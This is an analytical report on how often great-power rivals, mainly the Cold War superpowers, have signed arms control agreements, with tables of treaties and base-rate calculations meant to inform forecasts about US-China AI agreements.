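# How often great-power rivals reach arms control agreements, and what that implies for AI

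## Arms control, great-power rivalry and base rates

Arms control is cooperation between states that may one day fight each other, to limit their weapons or make war less likely. The best-known examples are the nuclear treaties that the United States and the Soviet Union signed during the Cold War, but the practice is older and has also covered warships, poison gas, bullets, the seabed and outer space. Most military competition goes on without it. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls arms control among states "the exception rather than the rule".

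Suppose two rivals are racing to develop a powerful technology, and a forecaster wants to estimate how likely they are to agree on limits within, say, five years. One sensible way to begin is to find out how often earlier rivals reached such agreements.

Arms control agreements have to be defined before they can be counted, as the AI diplomacy between the United States and China in late 2026 shows. After a summit in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) observed that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. By 11 November, the two sides planned to discuss "superintelligence" in Shenzhen, share testing methods and open a direct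 line for alerts about serious incidents, all while continuing to compete, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These steps are at least a near miss if arms control includes every step that lowers the risk of a dangerous misunderstanding, but they don't count if it includes only limits on what states may build.

### What arms control is, and why rivals would want it

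The most widely used definition of arms control dates from 1961, when the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*. They defined it as any military cooperation between "potential enemies" meant to make war less likely, to limit "its scope and violence if it occurs", or to reduce the financial and political burden of staying prepared for it. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, a book on why adversaries sign such agreements, points out that this definition specifies the goals of arms control but leaves its content open. An agreement can therefore qualify without reducing the number of weapons. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article also published in 1961, acknowledged that the level of armament might not fall by some measures.

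*Defining Arms Control* (2009), a post by the nuclear policy analyst Michael Krepon on the blog Arms Control Wonk, collects several other definitions from the time. Robert Bowie's covered any agreement among several powers to regulate their military capability, which would include deals between allies. Henry Kissinger held that the primary goal must be stability, meaning that each side's retaliatory forces could survive an attack. On a strict reading of Kissinger, an agreement that two navies sign mainly to save money hardly qualifies. Schelling and Halperin's definition is close to what a forecaster of rivalries needs, because it includes the money-saving treaty and, by referring to potential enemies, excludes most deals between friends.

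For the purpose of a count, an arms control agreement is a written commitment between potential enemies that limits weapons or their testing, placement or use, or that lowers the risk of war. Vaynman also studies only written agreements. States sometimes hold back by tacit understanding, and CNAS is willing to call that successful arms control, but such restraint is hard to count because it has no date and outsiders can seldom tell it from a lack of interest in the weapon.

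Rival states want arms control mostly because arming is expensive for both. If each side builds a hundred missiles to match the other's hundred, both have paid and neither is safer. According to CNAS, the wish to avoid such a race in battleships was a primary motive for the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Rivals also want to avoid a war that neither intended. Where weapons give a large advantage to whoever strikes first, even a peaceful state may attack because it expects an attack, and both would be better off with forces arranged so that striking first gained little. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, the political scientist Jervis calls it the "fundamental postulate" of the field that hostile states almost always have important military interests in common, since both can lose a war even if perhaps only one can win it. Governments' motives are usually mixed, however. *The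 Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that policymakers have pursued disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival at the same time, and uses the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences as its example.

Rivals hesitate to agree to arms control because the other side may cheat. Both would gain from mutual restraint, but each always has a reason to seek an edge, and a state can often develop new weapons in secret. Vaynman notes that misplaced trust can leave a state worse off than if it had armed all along. Inspectors could catch a cheat, but inspection may also expose weaknesses that an enemy can exploit. The argument for common interests also assumes that the rival is motivated at least partly by fear. Jervis concedes that if the rival is bent on expansion, there is less room for agreement, and in many areas good military policy will not be good arms control. A state in a rivalry can't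 easily tell which kind of opponent it faces. CNAS adds that states most need arms control during intense military competition or war, when they find trust hardest.

### Kinds of agreement

Arms control agreements differ in what they require states to give up. A ban prohibits a whole class of weapon. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is Arms Control?*, the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, was the first international treaty to ban the production of an entire class. A numerical cap limits how many of a weapon each side may have. The United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of ballistic missile launchers in 1972 under SALT I, the first agreement from their Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. A test limit restricts how states may test a weapon. According to Ifft's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear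 explosions everywhere except underground. In 1974 the two superpowers agreed to limit their underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

A rule on placement bans weapons from a particular location. The Outer Space Treaty forbids states to put nuclear weapons in orbit but does not restrict the ones they keep at home. A rule on use applies to conduct in war, and it can leave odd gaps. CNAS notes that the Hague Declaration of 1899 forbids expanding bullets on the battlefield, though police forces regularly fire them. A non-proliferation treaty is meant to stop a weapon from spreading to new owners. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-armed states and is intended to prevent any more.

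Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and advance notice of missile tests, lower the risk of misunderstanding but do not limit any weapons. The AI incident channel of September 2026 is one of these measures.

Many agreements fit more than one category. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bans both production and use. The distinctions still matter to a forecast, because some promises demand much less than others from a state in the middle of a race. Washington and Moscow could join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and keep adding warheads, because its immediate burden fell on countries without nuclear weapons. A low cap on warheads would have required them to stop. The useful distinction is whether an agreement sets a binding limit, meaning a legal obligation not to build, test, place or keep something. Hotlines and joint statements of principles do not.

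### Signature, ratification and entry into force

A treaty takes effect in steps, which the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* sets out, and years can pass between them. Negotiators adopt a text, and governments sign it. If the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind the state to its terms, but it does oblige the state, in good faith, to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state later accepts the treaty as binding by ratifying it. The interval gives the government time to win approval at home, which in the United States means two-thirds of the Senate. The treaty begins to bind its parties when it enters into force. For a treaty between two countries, that may be the day they exchange their ratification papers. A treaty among many countries usually enters into force only after a set number have ratified it, sometimes including particular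 states.

A memorandum of understanding typically needs no ratification, so the one on military crisis communications that the United States and China agreed to sign in September 2026 would not need Senate approval. A document's title is a poor guide to its legal weight, since "treaty", "agreement" and "protocol" have no fixed meanings in state practice, and a "declaration" may or may not be binding.

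An arms control treaty can enter into force long after it is signed. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), usually called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, on 3 July 1974. It limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but it did not enter into force until 11 December 1990, after the two sides had negotiated new verification rules. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), each government announced in 1976 that it would observe the limit while ratification was pending. Suppose a forecaster had been asked at the start of 1973 whether the superpowers would agree within five years to limit the size of underground tests. The right answer would have been yes if agreement meant signature or a declared policy of observing the limit, but no if it meant entry into force, which came about thirteen years after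 that period ended.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear test explosions, has done worse. It opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force. By September 2026, 188 countries had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, but it cannot take effect until all 44 listed states ratify. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* names nine of those whose ratification is missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to mirror the American position, according to the Arms Control Association. Even so, North Korea is the only country to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in 2017, so nearly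 all countries have refrained from testing even though the treaty is not in force.

Signature is the natural event to count when measuring how often rivals reach agreement, because it marks when both governments accepted a text. A forecast about binding limits also needs to consider entry into force. The question "Will the United States and China have an AI treaty by 2031?" can't be scored until it specifies whether signature is enough or the treaty must also be in force.

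### Which states count as rivals

A great-power rivalry here is a period in which two or more of the strongest states treat each other as their main military threat. The United States and the Soviet Union fit this definition for most of the four decades after the Second World War. Other cases are less clear. The United States and Japan fought on the same side in the First World War and were soon planning fleets against each other, so any start date is a judgement.

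Under this definition, an agreement counts only if great powers join it. The Ottawa Treaty, in force since 1999, bans antipersonnel land mines and has many members, but the United States, China and Russia have not joined. Whatever it has done for civilians, it therefore doesn't count as a case of great powers agreeing to limit themselves.

It also removes two sorts of agreement that often appear in lists of arms control. The Treaty of Versailles disarmed Germany in 1919, and Vaynman includes it in a catalogue of about 225 agreements since 1713. Including it suits a general study but would mislead a forecaster, because Germany had lost the war and had no real power to refuse, whereas neither Washington nor Beijing can dictate terms to the other. *Arms Control and Arms Race*, an encyclopedia entry, similarly distinguishes the disarmament that the United Nations forced on Iraq in the 1990s from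 arms control, which scholars normally take to imply reciprocity and restraints that both sides have accepted.

Treaties among friendly states are a misleading guide to rivals for a less obvious reason. Friendly states worry less about cheating, which might make them more willing to sign, but Vaynman argues that states which already expect restraint from each other can often do without a formal agreement. Their rate of signing could therefore be high or low for reasons that have little to do with rivalry.

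### Base rates and denominators

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a defined set of past cases, called the reference class. Leaving out Versailles was a choice of reference class. The rate is a fraction, with the number of times the event happened as the numerator and the number of occasions on which it could have happened as the denominator. Forecasters start with the base rate before considering what is special about the case they are forecasting.

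The choice of denominator often affects a base rate more than disputes over which agreements to count. Suppose two states were rivals for 50 years, developed 20 kinds of weapon between them, and signed five binding limits, each in a different year and on a different weapon. They signed a limit in 10% of the years (5 of 50) and on 25% of the weapons (5 of 20). The 10% is a starting point for estimating the chance that they will sign a limit on any weapon next year, and the 25% for estimating the chance that a given weapon will come under a limit at some point during the rivalry.

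Neither fits the question about one technology over five years, which needs a denominator that combines weapons and years. If all 20 weapons existed from the beginning, there were five limits in 1,000 weapon-years. That is a rate of 0.5% a year for any one weapon, or about 2.5% over five years.

The choice of reference class can change the estimated rate just as much. If the two states signed all five limits during a single decade of better relations, the rate was one every two years in that decade and zero in the other forty years. A forecaster then has to judge, not calculate, which period the present resembles.

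The cases in which rivals could have reached an agreement (the denominator of the base rate) are also harder to count than the agreements they did reach. Article 102 of the United Nations Charter requires member states to register every treaty they conclude, which creates a public record of agreements. There is no such record of talks that never opened or weapons that no government thought of limiting.

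## How many agreements rivals have signed

Published counts of arms control agreements range from 22 to about 225, mostly because scholars made different choices about what to include. Only a small part of any total consists of agreements in which great powers limited themselves during a rivalry.

### Why the totals differ

In the largest count, Vaynman's catalogue of agreements since 1713, arms control is slightly more frequent than war between states. This comparison makes arms control look more common than it is, because states arm continuously but fight wars only occasionally. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) puts the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2% of its output. Vaynman's total is also high because it includes demilitarised zones, imposed terms such as those of Versailles, and other treaties that ended wars.

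Researchers at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre released a public database of arms control agreements in June 2024 and extended it a year later (*Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*). It begins in 1817, when the United States and Britain agreed to limit their warships on the Great Lakes, and its second version contains 128 agreements. The later start probably explains only part of the difference from Vaynman's total, since most arms control dates from the twentieth century. The Uppsala list is also not limited to agreements between rivals. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues, 2026) used it to study the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapon sales, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a political agreement that needed no ratification.

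Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* lists every agreement proposed since 1945, with dates of signature and entry into force where applicable. Because it includes failed proposals, it comes closest of these datasets to providing a denominator for a success rate, though it omits weapons that nobody proposed to limit. CNAS's appendix of historical attempts, which begins with ancient prohibitions, also includes failures, such as the efforts to restrain submarine warfare and the bombing of cities, alongside the ban on blinding lasers. That list is more useful for studying why restraint holds than how often governments sign.

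The smallest count, in Lippert's *Adversarial Conventional Arms Control in Europe* (2025), is 22 cases since the end of the First World War. It covers only Europe and only limits on the quantity or location of conventional weapons, which excludes hotlines, export controls and nearly all nuclear treaties. Lippert includes the peace treaties imposed on defeated states because every side formally signed them. The treaties that ended the First World War count as one case, and the London naval treaties of 1930 and 1936 count as another. Counting each peace treaty from the two world wars separately raises the total to 37.

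### Great powers within the totals

The headline totals from Vaynman and Uppsala do not separate great-power rivals from everyone else. Lippert's cases do come with that information, and 15 of the 22 involved a great-power rivalry. But those 15 include the ceasefire in Georgia in 2008, the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine and the demilitarisation of the Åland Islands. Only five of them set numerical limits on the rivals' own weapons:

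- the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922
- the London naval treaties
- the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935
- the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which qualifies as conventional because it banned missiles whatever warhead they carried
- the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) of 1990

A forecaster who wants to count agreements between great-power rivals has to go through the treaties one at a time. This is easiest for the Cold War, because the same two rivals faced each other for more than forty years and left good records.

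### Binding limits that both superpowers signed

Between 1947 and 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union both signed 17 agreements that placed a legal limit on weapons. In the last column, "own means" stands for unilateral monitoring, in which a state checks on its rival using satellites, seismometers and spies. Inspections and data exchange are cooperative monitoring, which requires the rival's help.

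| Agreement | Signed | In force | What it limited | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | 1 Dec 1959 | 23 Jun 1961 | Military bases, manoeuvres and weapon tests in Antarctica | Inspection of any station at any time |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 5 Aug 1963 | 10 Oct 1963 | Nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water | Own means; no monitoring clause |
| Outer Space Treaty | 27 Jan 1967 | 10 Oct 1967 | Weapons of mass destruction in orbit; bases and weapons on the moon | Own means; visits to stations on the moon |
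| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1 Jul 1968 | 5 Mar 1970 | Spread of nuclear weapons to other states | International inspections, required only in states without nuclear weapons |
| Seabed Treaty | 11 Feb 1971 | 18 May 1972 | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor outside coastal waters | Own means; inspection by agreement |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 10 Apr 1972 | 26 Mar 1975 | Making and keeping biological weapons | Consultation and complaints to the UN |
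| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 26 May 1972 | 3 Oct 1972 | Missile defences | Own means |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 26 May 1972 | 3 Oct 1972 | Numbers of long-range missile launchers | Own means |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 3 Jul 1974 | 11 Dec 1990 | Underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons | Own means and data exchange; on-site measurement added in 1990 |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | 28 May 1976 | 11 Dec 1990 | Size of nuclear explosions for civilian purposes | Own means and data exchange; observers at some large blasts |
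| Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) | 18 May 1977 | 5 Oct 1978 | Altering the environment as a method of attack | Consultation and complaints to the UN |
| SALT II | 18 Jun 1979 | Never | Numbers of long-range missile launchers and bombers | Own means and agreed data |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Opened 10 Apr 1981 | 2 Dec 1983 | Use of mines, booby traps, incendiaries and undetectable fragments | None |
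| INF Treaty | 8 Dec 1987 | 1 Jun 1988 | Land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections, data exchange and own means |
| US–Soviet chemical weapons agreement | 1 Jun 1990 | Never | Production of chemical weapons; stocks above 5,000 tonnes | Inspections and data exchange |
| CFE Treaty | 19 Nov 1990 | 9 Nov 1992 | Tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles and aircraft in Europe | Inspections, data exchange and own means |
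| START I | 31 Jul 1991 | 5 Dec 1994 | Long-range nuclear missiles and bombers, and their warheads | Inspections, data exchange and own means |

The 1990 chemical weapons agreement counts because George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it, although it never took effect. Several other agreements nearly qualified. A 1974 protocol cut each side's permitted missile-defence sites from two to one, but it amended the ABM Treaty rather than being a new agreement. The Moon Agreement of 1979 was open to both superpowers, but neither signed it. Both signed a protocol to the treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-free zone, ten years apart, but it protects Latin American states and does little to restrain the superpowers against each other. The peace treaties of 1947 and the 1990 settlement on Germany limited the forces of third countries.

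Seventeen is a generous count, because only 14 of the agreements were binding limits on the superpowers in the strict sense. Of the other three, the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the superpowers to give nuclear weapons to others but does not limit how many they may have. ENMOD and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restrict only what armies may do in war, and the United States did not ratify the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons until 1995.

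The 17 agreements are also not fully independent of each other. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty and the SALT I agreement on the same day, and both came out of the same negotiation. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty closed a loophole in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty that would have let either side call a large weapon test a civilian blast. Even if all 17 appear in both large catalogues, they make up under 8% of Vaynman's total and about 13% of Uppsala's.

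The agreements are also clustered in time. The superpowers signed none in the first twelve years of the Cold War, then one in 1959, three in the 1960s, eight in the 1970s, two in the 1980s and three in 1990–91. On the stricter count of 14, the 1970s still account for half. Between SALT II in June 1979 and the INF Treaty in December 1987, the only new agreement was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

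Fifteen of the 17 agreements eventually entered into force. Strict inspection requirements do not seem to have determined which ones did. START I, which sent inspectors to missile bases, took effect, while SALT II, which relied mainly on satellites, never did. In the Uppsala data as a whole, Sánchez García and colleagues also found no statistically significant relationship between the number of verification mechanisms in a treaty and the share of signatories that failed to ratify it.

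### How much oversight the agreements had

In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre held a two-day research sprint in which small teams looked for patterns in its database. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, sorts the 128 agreements into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body has access rights and can confirm what states report. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks. At the third, they can only raise concerns with each other. The lowest level, with no oversight at all, holds nearly 40% of the agreements. States reached 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

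These figures give a rough picture, but they need several corrections before they can guide a forecast about rivals. One is that most of the checking is not independent. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, examined the 99 verification mechanisms in the same database and found that institutions such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, operate only 21% of them. Under bilateral treaties, the parties inspect each other in 58 of 61 cases. Under the INF Treaty, a typical example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah (Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*).

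SALT I had no inspections, although Tefera and colleagues also name SALT among the achievements of independent inspection, together with INF, START and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Coe and Vaynman argue that SALT I succeeded where similar talks had failed in 1964 because satellites had become good enough to count missile launchers. In both the ABM Treaty and SALT I, each side promised not to interfere with the other's surveillance. Leklem and Maheshwari found ten clauses of this kind in the database, all in bilateral treaties.

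The 40% figure probably overstates how many agreements went unchecked, because none of the four levels covers unilateral monitoring. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, for example, has no monitoring clause and would presumably be placed at the lowest level, but each superpower could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance and did not have to rely on trust alone.

A burst of verification in the 1990s is plausible, since START I, the CFE Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty all date from then. But much of it came after the Soviet Union had dissolved, when Washington and Moscow were no longer clearly rivals. The zero for the 2000s is more doubtful, because in 2006 five Central Asian states signed a treaty that bans nuclear weapons from their region and requires them to accept IAEA inspections. The database may omit this treaty or code its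 inspection clause differently. The zero looks right for the great powers, since the only nuclear treaty the United States and Russia signed that decade had no verification provisions of its own. The two-day projects also differ on the number of agreements. Chennery and colleagues spread the 99 mechanisms over 31 agreements, and Leklem and Maheshwari over 33.

The superpowers' own 17 agreements give a clearer picture:

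- **Inspection of their own territory or forces (5):** Peaceful Nuclear Explosions, INF, the chemical weapons agreement, CFE and START I.
- **Inspection only in other places (4):** Antarctic, Outer Space, Non-Proliferation and Seabed.
- **Own means, with at most some exchange of data (5):** Limited Test Ban, ABM, SALT I, Threshold Test Ban as signed in 1974, and SALT II.
- **Consultation, complaints or nothing (3):** Biological Weapons, ENMOD and Certain Conventional Weapons.

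Four of the five agreements that allowed inspections on the rivals' own territory date from 1987 or later. Coe and Vaynman state in an online appendix that the Soviet Union accepted no agreement with inspections on its territory before the late 1980s. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty is a small exception, since its 1976 text allowed American observers at certain large group explosions, but it did not enter into force until 1990. For most of the Cold War, the superpowers signed limits that they could check from outside or by inspecting places neither side minded opening. Inspections in Antarctica, for example, posed no threat to Soviet forces elsewhere.

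*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how strongly agreements are verified on a scale from 0 to 100, using features such as the depth of access and whether inspections happen automatically. START I scored 58.69 and the INF Treaty 53.74, far above the Seabed Treaty's 13.82. The low scores are less convincing, because the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, scored 18.82, while the Antarctic Treaty, which opens every station to inspection, scored 17.35. The team chose the weights itself, and the scores distinguish the inspection treaties of the late Cold War from the other agreements better than they rank those others.

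### Confidence-building measures

Washington and Moscow also agreed on at least 13 confidence-building measures. Three of them (Helsinki, Stockholm and Vienna) were political commitments among many European and North American states.

| Year | Measure | What it provided |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Hotline agreement | Direct communications link between the two capitals |
| 1971 | Accident Measures Agreement | Warning of accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosions |
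| 1971 | Hotline modernisation | Satellite links |
| 1972 | Incidents at Sea Agreement | Rules for warships and aircraft that meet at sea |
| 1973 | Prevention of Nuclear War Agreement | Consultation when nuclear war threatens |
| 1975 | Helsinki Final Act | Notice of large military manoeuvres in Europe |
| 1984 | Hotline upgrade | Fax transmission |
| 1986 | Stockholm Document | Earlier notice of manoeuvres, with on-site inspection |
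| 1987 | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres | Permanent offices for exchanging notifications |
| 1988 | Launch notification agreement | Notice of long-range missile launches |
| 1989 | Dangerous Military Activities Agreement | Rules for forces operating close to each other |
| 1989 | Strategic exercises agreement | Notice of major exercises with nuclear bombers |
| 1990 | Vienna Document | Yearly exchange of data on forces in Europe |

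The record only weakly supports the idea that rivals keep signing these less demanding agreements when they cannot agree to limit weapons. From 1976 to 1985 the superpowers agreed to little of this kind beyond adding a fax machine to their hotline. Five of the six measures from the 1980s came after Gorbachev took power in 1985, when progress on limiting weapons was also picking up.

### After 1991

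The United States and Russia kept signing limits after the Soviet Union dissolved, but fewer of them took full effect. START II, signed in January 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, but it never entered into force. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature the same month and took effect in 1997. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty followed in 1996. An adapted version of the CFE Treaty, signed in 1999, never entered into force. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 capped deployed strategic warheads, and New START, signed in 2010, lowered the cap and restored inspections. Tefera and colleagues note that New START expired in February 2026 with no successor in sight. Both countries also joined the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, a confidence-building measure that let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory.

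These later agreements are weaker evidence about rivals, because in the 1990s the two governments were working together to secure and eliminate Soviet-era nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A state seldom pays to guard the arsenal of a country it regards as its main military threat, but the United States allocated more than $1 billion a year to this work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023).

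## From the record to yearly rates and waiting times

The history of great-power arms control supports an 85% chance that two rivals like the Cold War superpowers will sign a limit on some weapon within five years, and an 8% chance that rivals will sign a limit on one particular technology in the same period. Both figures come from sound arithmetic on reasonable data. A forecaster who picks the wrong denominator can be off by a factor of ten before considering the details of the case.

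### Agreements per year of rivalry

LibreTexts' *Nuclear Arms Control Treaties* dates the Cold War from 1947 to 1991, which is 45 calendar years. In that time the superpowers signed 17 limits on weapons, or 0.38 a year, an average of one every 2.6 years. Counting from 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, raises the rate only slightly, to 0.40 a year. Vaynman's catalogue lists roughly 225 agreements since 1713, or about 0.7 a year, but it covers every state in the world.

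Turning a yearly rate into the chance of an agreement within five years requires an assumption about how agreements are spread over time. The simplest is that they arrive independently of each other at a constant rate (a Poisson process). The chance of seeing none in *t* years is then e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the yearly rate. For the superpowers, *r* is about 0.38, so *rt* over five years is 1.89. The chance of no agreement is therefore e^(−1.89), or about 15%, and the chance of at least one is about 85%.

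The actual record, cut into nine windows of five years, looks like this:

| Window | Limits signed |
|---|---|
| 1947–51 | 0 |
| 1952–56 | 0 |
| 1957–61 | 1 |
| 1962–66 | 1 |
| 1967–71 | 3 |
| 1972–76 | 5 |
| 1977–81 | 3 |
| 1982–86 | 0 |
| 1987–91 | 4 |

Six of the nine windows (67%) contain an agreement, compared with the Poisson chance of 85%. One could object that the 85% counts the ABM Treaty and SALT I separately, although Nixon and Brezhnev signed them on the same day. Merging them leaves 16 events, or 0.36 a year, and lowers the Poisson chance only slightly, to 83%. The number of windows with an agreement stays at six.

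### Clustering

The gap between 85% and 67% suggests that agreements came in clusters. For the same total number of agreements, having several in one window leaves more windows with none.

However, the evidence for clustering is weaker than it looks. A Poisson process with this rate would leave 1.4 of the nine windows empty on average. Three were empty, and chance alone would produce three or more about one time in seven. The result also depends on where the windows start. Of the 41 runs of five consecutive years between 1947 and 1991, 32 (78%) contain an agreement, compared with six of the nine fixed windows (67%). The only empty run after 1959 is 1982–86, which happens to be one of the fixed windows.

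The unevenness of the counts is slightly better evidence of clustering. In a Poisson process, the variance of the counts should be about equal to their mean. Here it is 1.9 times the mean, and chance would produce a ratio that high only about 5% of the time. Counting the ABM Treaty and SALT I as one agreement raises this to about 10%, which weakens the case for clustering, though it barely changes the rate.

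There are still good reasons to believe that agreements cluster. A change of leader or a crisis can affect negotiations on several weapons at once, and one treaty can make the next easier. According to CNAS, the Cold War nuclear treaties probably had such a snowball effect. Arms controllers also remember the record as uneven. Many look back on the decade from 1988 to 1998 as a "golden era", according to Edelman (2021) in *Arms Control*.

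An article in War on the Rocks argues that states have reached agreements in times of bad relations as well as good. The superpower record also gives little evidence that an agreement in one window predicted another in the next. Of the five windows with an agreement that were followed by another window within the Cold War, four were followed by one that also had an agreement. Of the three windows without an agreement, two were followed by a window with one. With only eight cases, the difference between four in five and two in three is far too small to mean anything.

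The rate of agreement changed most in December 1959, when the Antarctic Treaty ended twelve years without a limit. The superpowers signed 16 more limits in the next 32 years, or 0.5 a year, which implies a 92% chance of at least one in five years. The average over both periods is 0.38 a year, which implies an 85% chance but describes neither period well. A forecaster who thinks a new rivalry resembles the early Cold War should therefore expect a chance much lower than 85%, and one who thinks it resembles the later decades should expect a slightly higher one.

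### Stricter classes of agreement

The 17 agreements include treaties that asked little of either superpower. The chance falls quickly for more demanding ones:

| Class of agreement | Signed 1947–91 | Per year | Poisson chance in five years | Windows with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All limits | 17 | 0.38 | 85% | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| Binding limits on the superpowers themselves | 14 | 0.31 | 79% | 6 of 9 (67%) |
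| Limits with inspection on the rivals' own territory | 5 | 0.11 | 43% | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| Verified cuts in deployed nuclear missiles | 2 | 0.04 | 20% | 1 of 9 (11%) |

The strict definition of a binding limit changes little, because other agreements fell in the same windows as the three treaties it removes.

Inspection makes much more difference. Four of the five agreements with inspection on the rivals' own territory came in 1987–91. This clustering is plainly why the Poisson figure of 43% is about twice the share of five-year windows that actually contained such an agreement. The chance of one was probably low for four decades and then high for about five years. In 1960 or 1980, 43% would have been too high an estimate for the next five years.

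Only the INF Treaty of 1987 and START I in 1991 required both sides to get rid of deployed nuclear missiles under inspection. A forecaster interested in actual reductions therefore has two successes to count, both in the last five years of the rivalry, when nuclear missiles had been in service for decades.

### Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 1986 wanted to estimate the chance of a verified cut in nuclear missiles within five years. The record showed none in 40 years. Dividing zero cuts by 40 years gives a yearly rate of zero, which is too confident an estimate, because something that hasn't happened in 40 years may still be possible.

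The usual remedy is Laplace's rule of succession. It estimates the chance of success on the next trial as

(successes + 1) / (trials + 2).

The forecaster of 1986 had eight five-year windows without a success, so the rule gives (0 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 10%. The added numbers work like one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. They come from initially treating every success rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely, then updating on the evidence. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) calls this idea the oldest Bayesian account of this kind of induction after Bayes's own.

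The rule requires dividing time into trials, but there is no natural way to do this, and the choice changes the answer. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of two seismologists who have seen no earthquake in a region for ten years and want the chance of one in the next ten. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 1/3. The other treats each year as a trial and gets 10/21, or 48%. They have the same evidence but different starting assumptions. The rule initially gives every trial a 50% chance of an earthquake, so using ten yearly trials assumes from the start that an earthquake within the decade is much more likely.

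Sevilla and Erdil replace the trials with continuous time. If *S* successes occurred in a fixed period of *T* years, they put the chance of at least one in the next *t* years at

1 − (1 + *t*/*T*)^−(*S* + 1).

For missile cuts at the end of 1986, *S* = 0, *T* = 40 and *t* = 5, which gives 11%. The choice of method hardly matters here because the record is fairly long. With all 45 years and both successes, the formula gives 27%, compared with 20% from the simple Poisson calculation and 18% from Laplace's rule applied to one success in nine windows. For all 17 agreements, the formula and the Poisson calculation both give 85%, because the imaginary success matters less when there are more real ones.

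That is also the main weakness of these formulas. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the rule usually overstates the chance of unprecedented events because it ignores what people knew at the start. In 1947 it would have given a 50% chance of verified missile cuts by 1951, when neither superpower had any nuclear missiles to cut. The post recommends adding more imaginary failures to make the starting probability reasonable. If a forecaster thought 10% was reasonable for the first window, they would add eight extra failures, and after eight windows without a success the estimate would be 1/18, or just under 6%. Sevilla and Erdil accept that their formula has the same bias when a success was always likely to take a long time.

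The starting date is also a judgement. Nobody could limit long-range missiles before they existed, so the count might start in 1957, when the Soviet Union first tested one successfully. Thirty years without a verified cut gives a 14% chance of one in the next five years. Any estimate between 6% and 14% is therefore defensible for 1986. The superpowers signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, which is only weak evidence against the method, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. But the formula uses very little information. It leaves out that by 1986 Gorbachev was in power and negotiators were discussing the INF Treaty.

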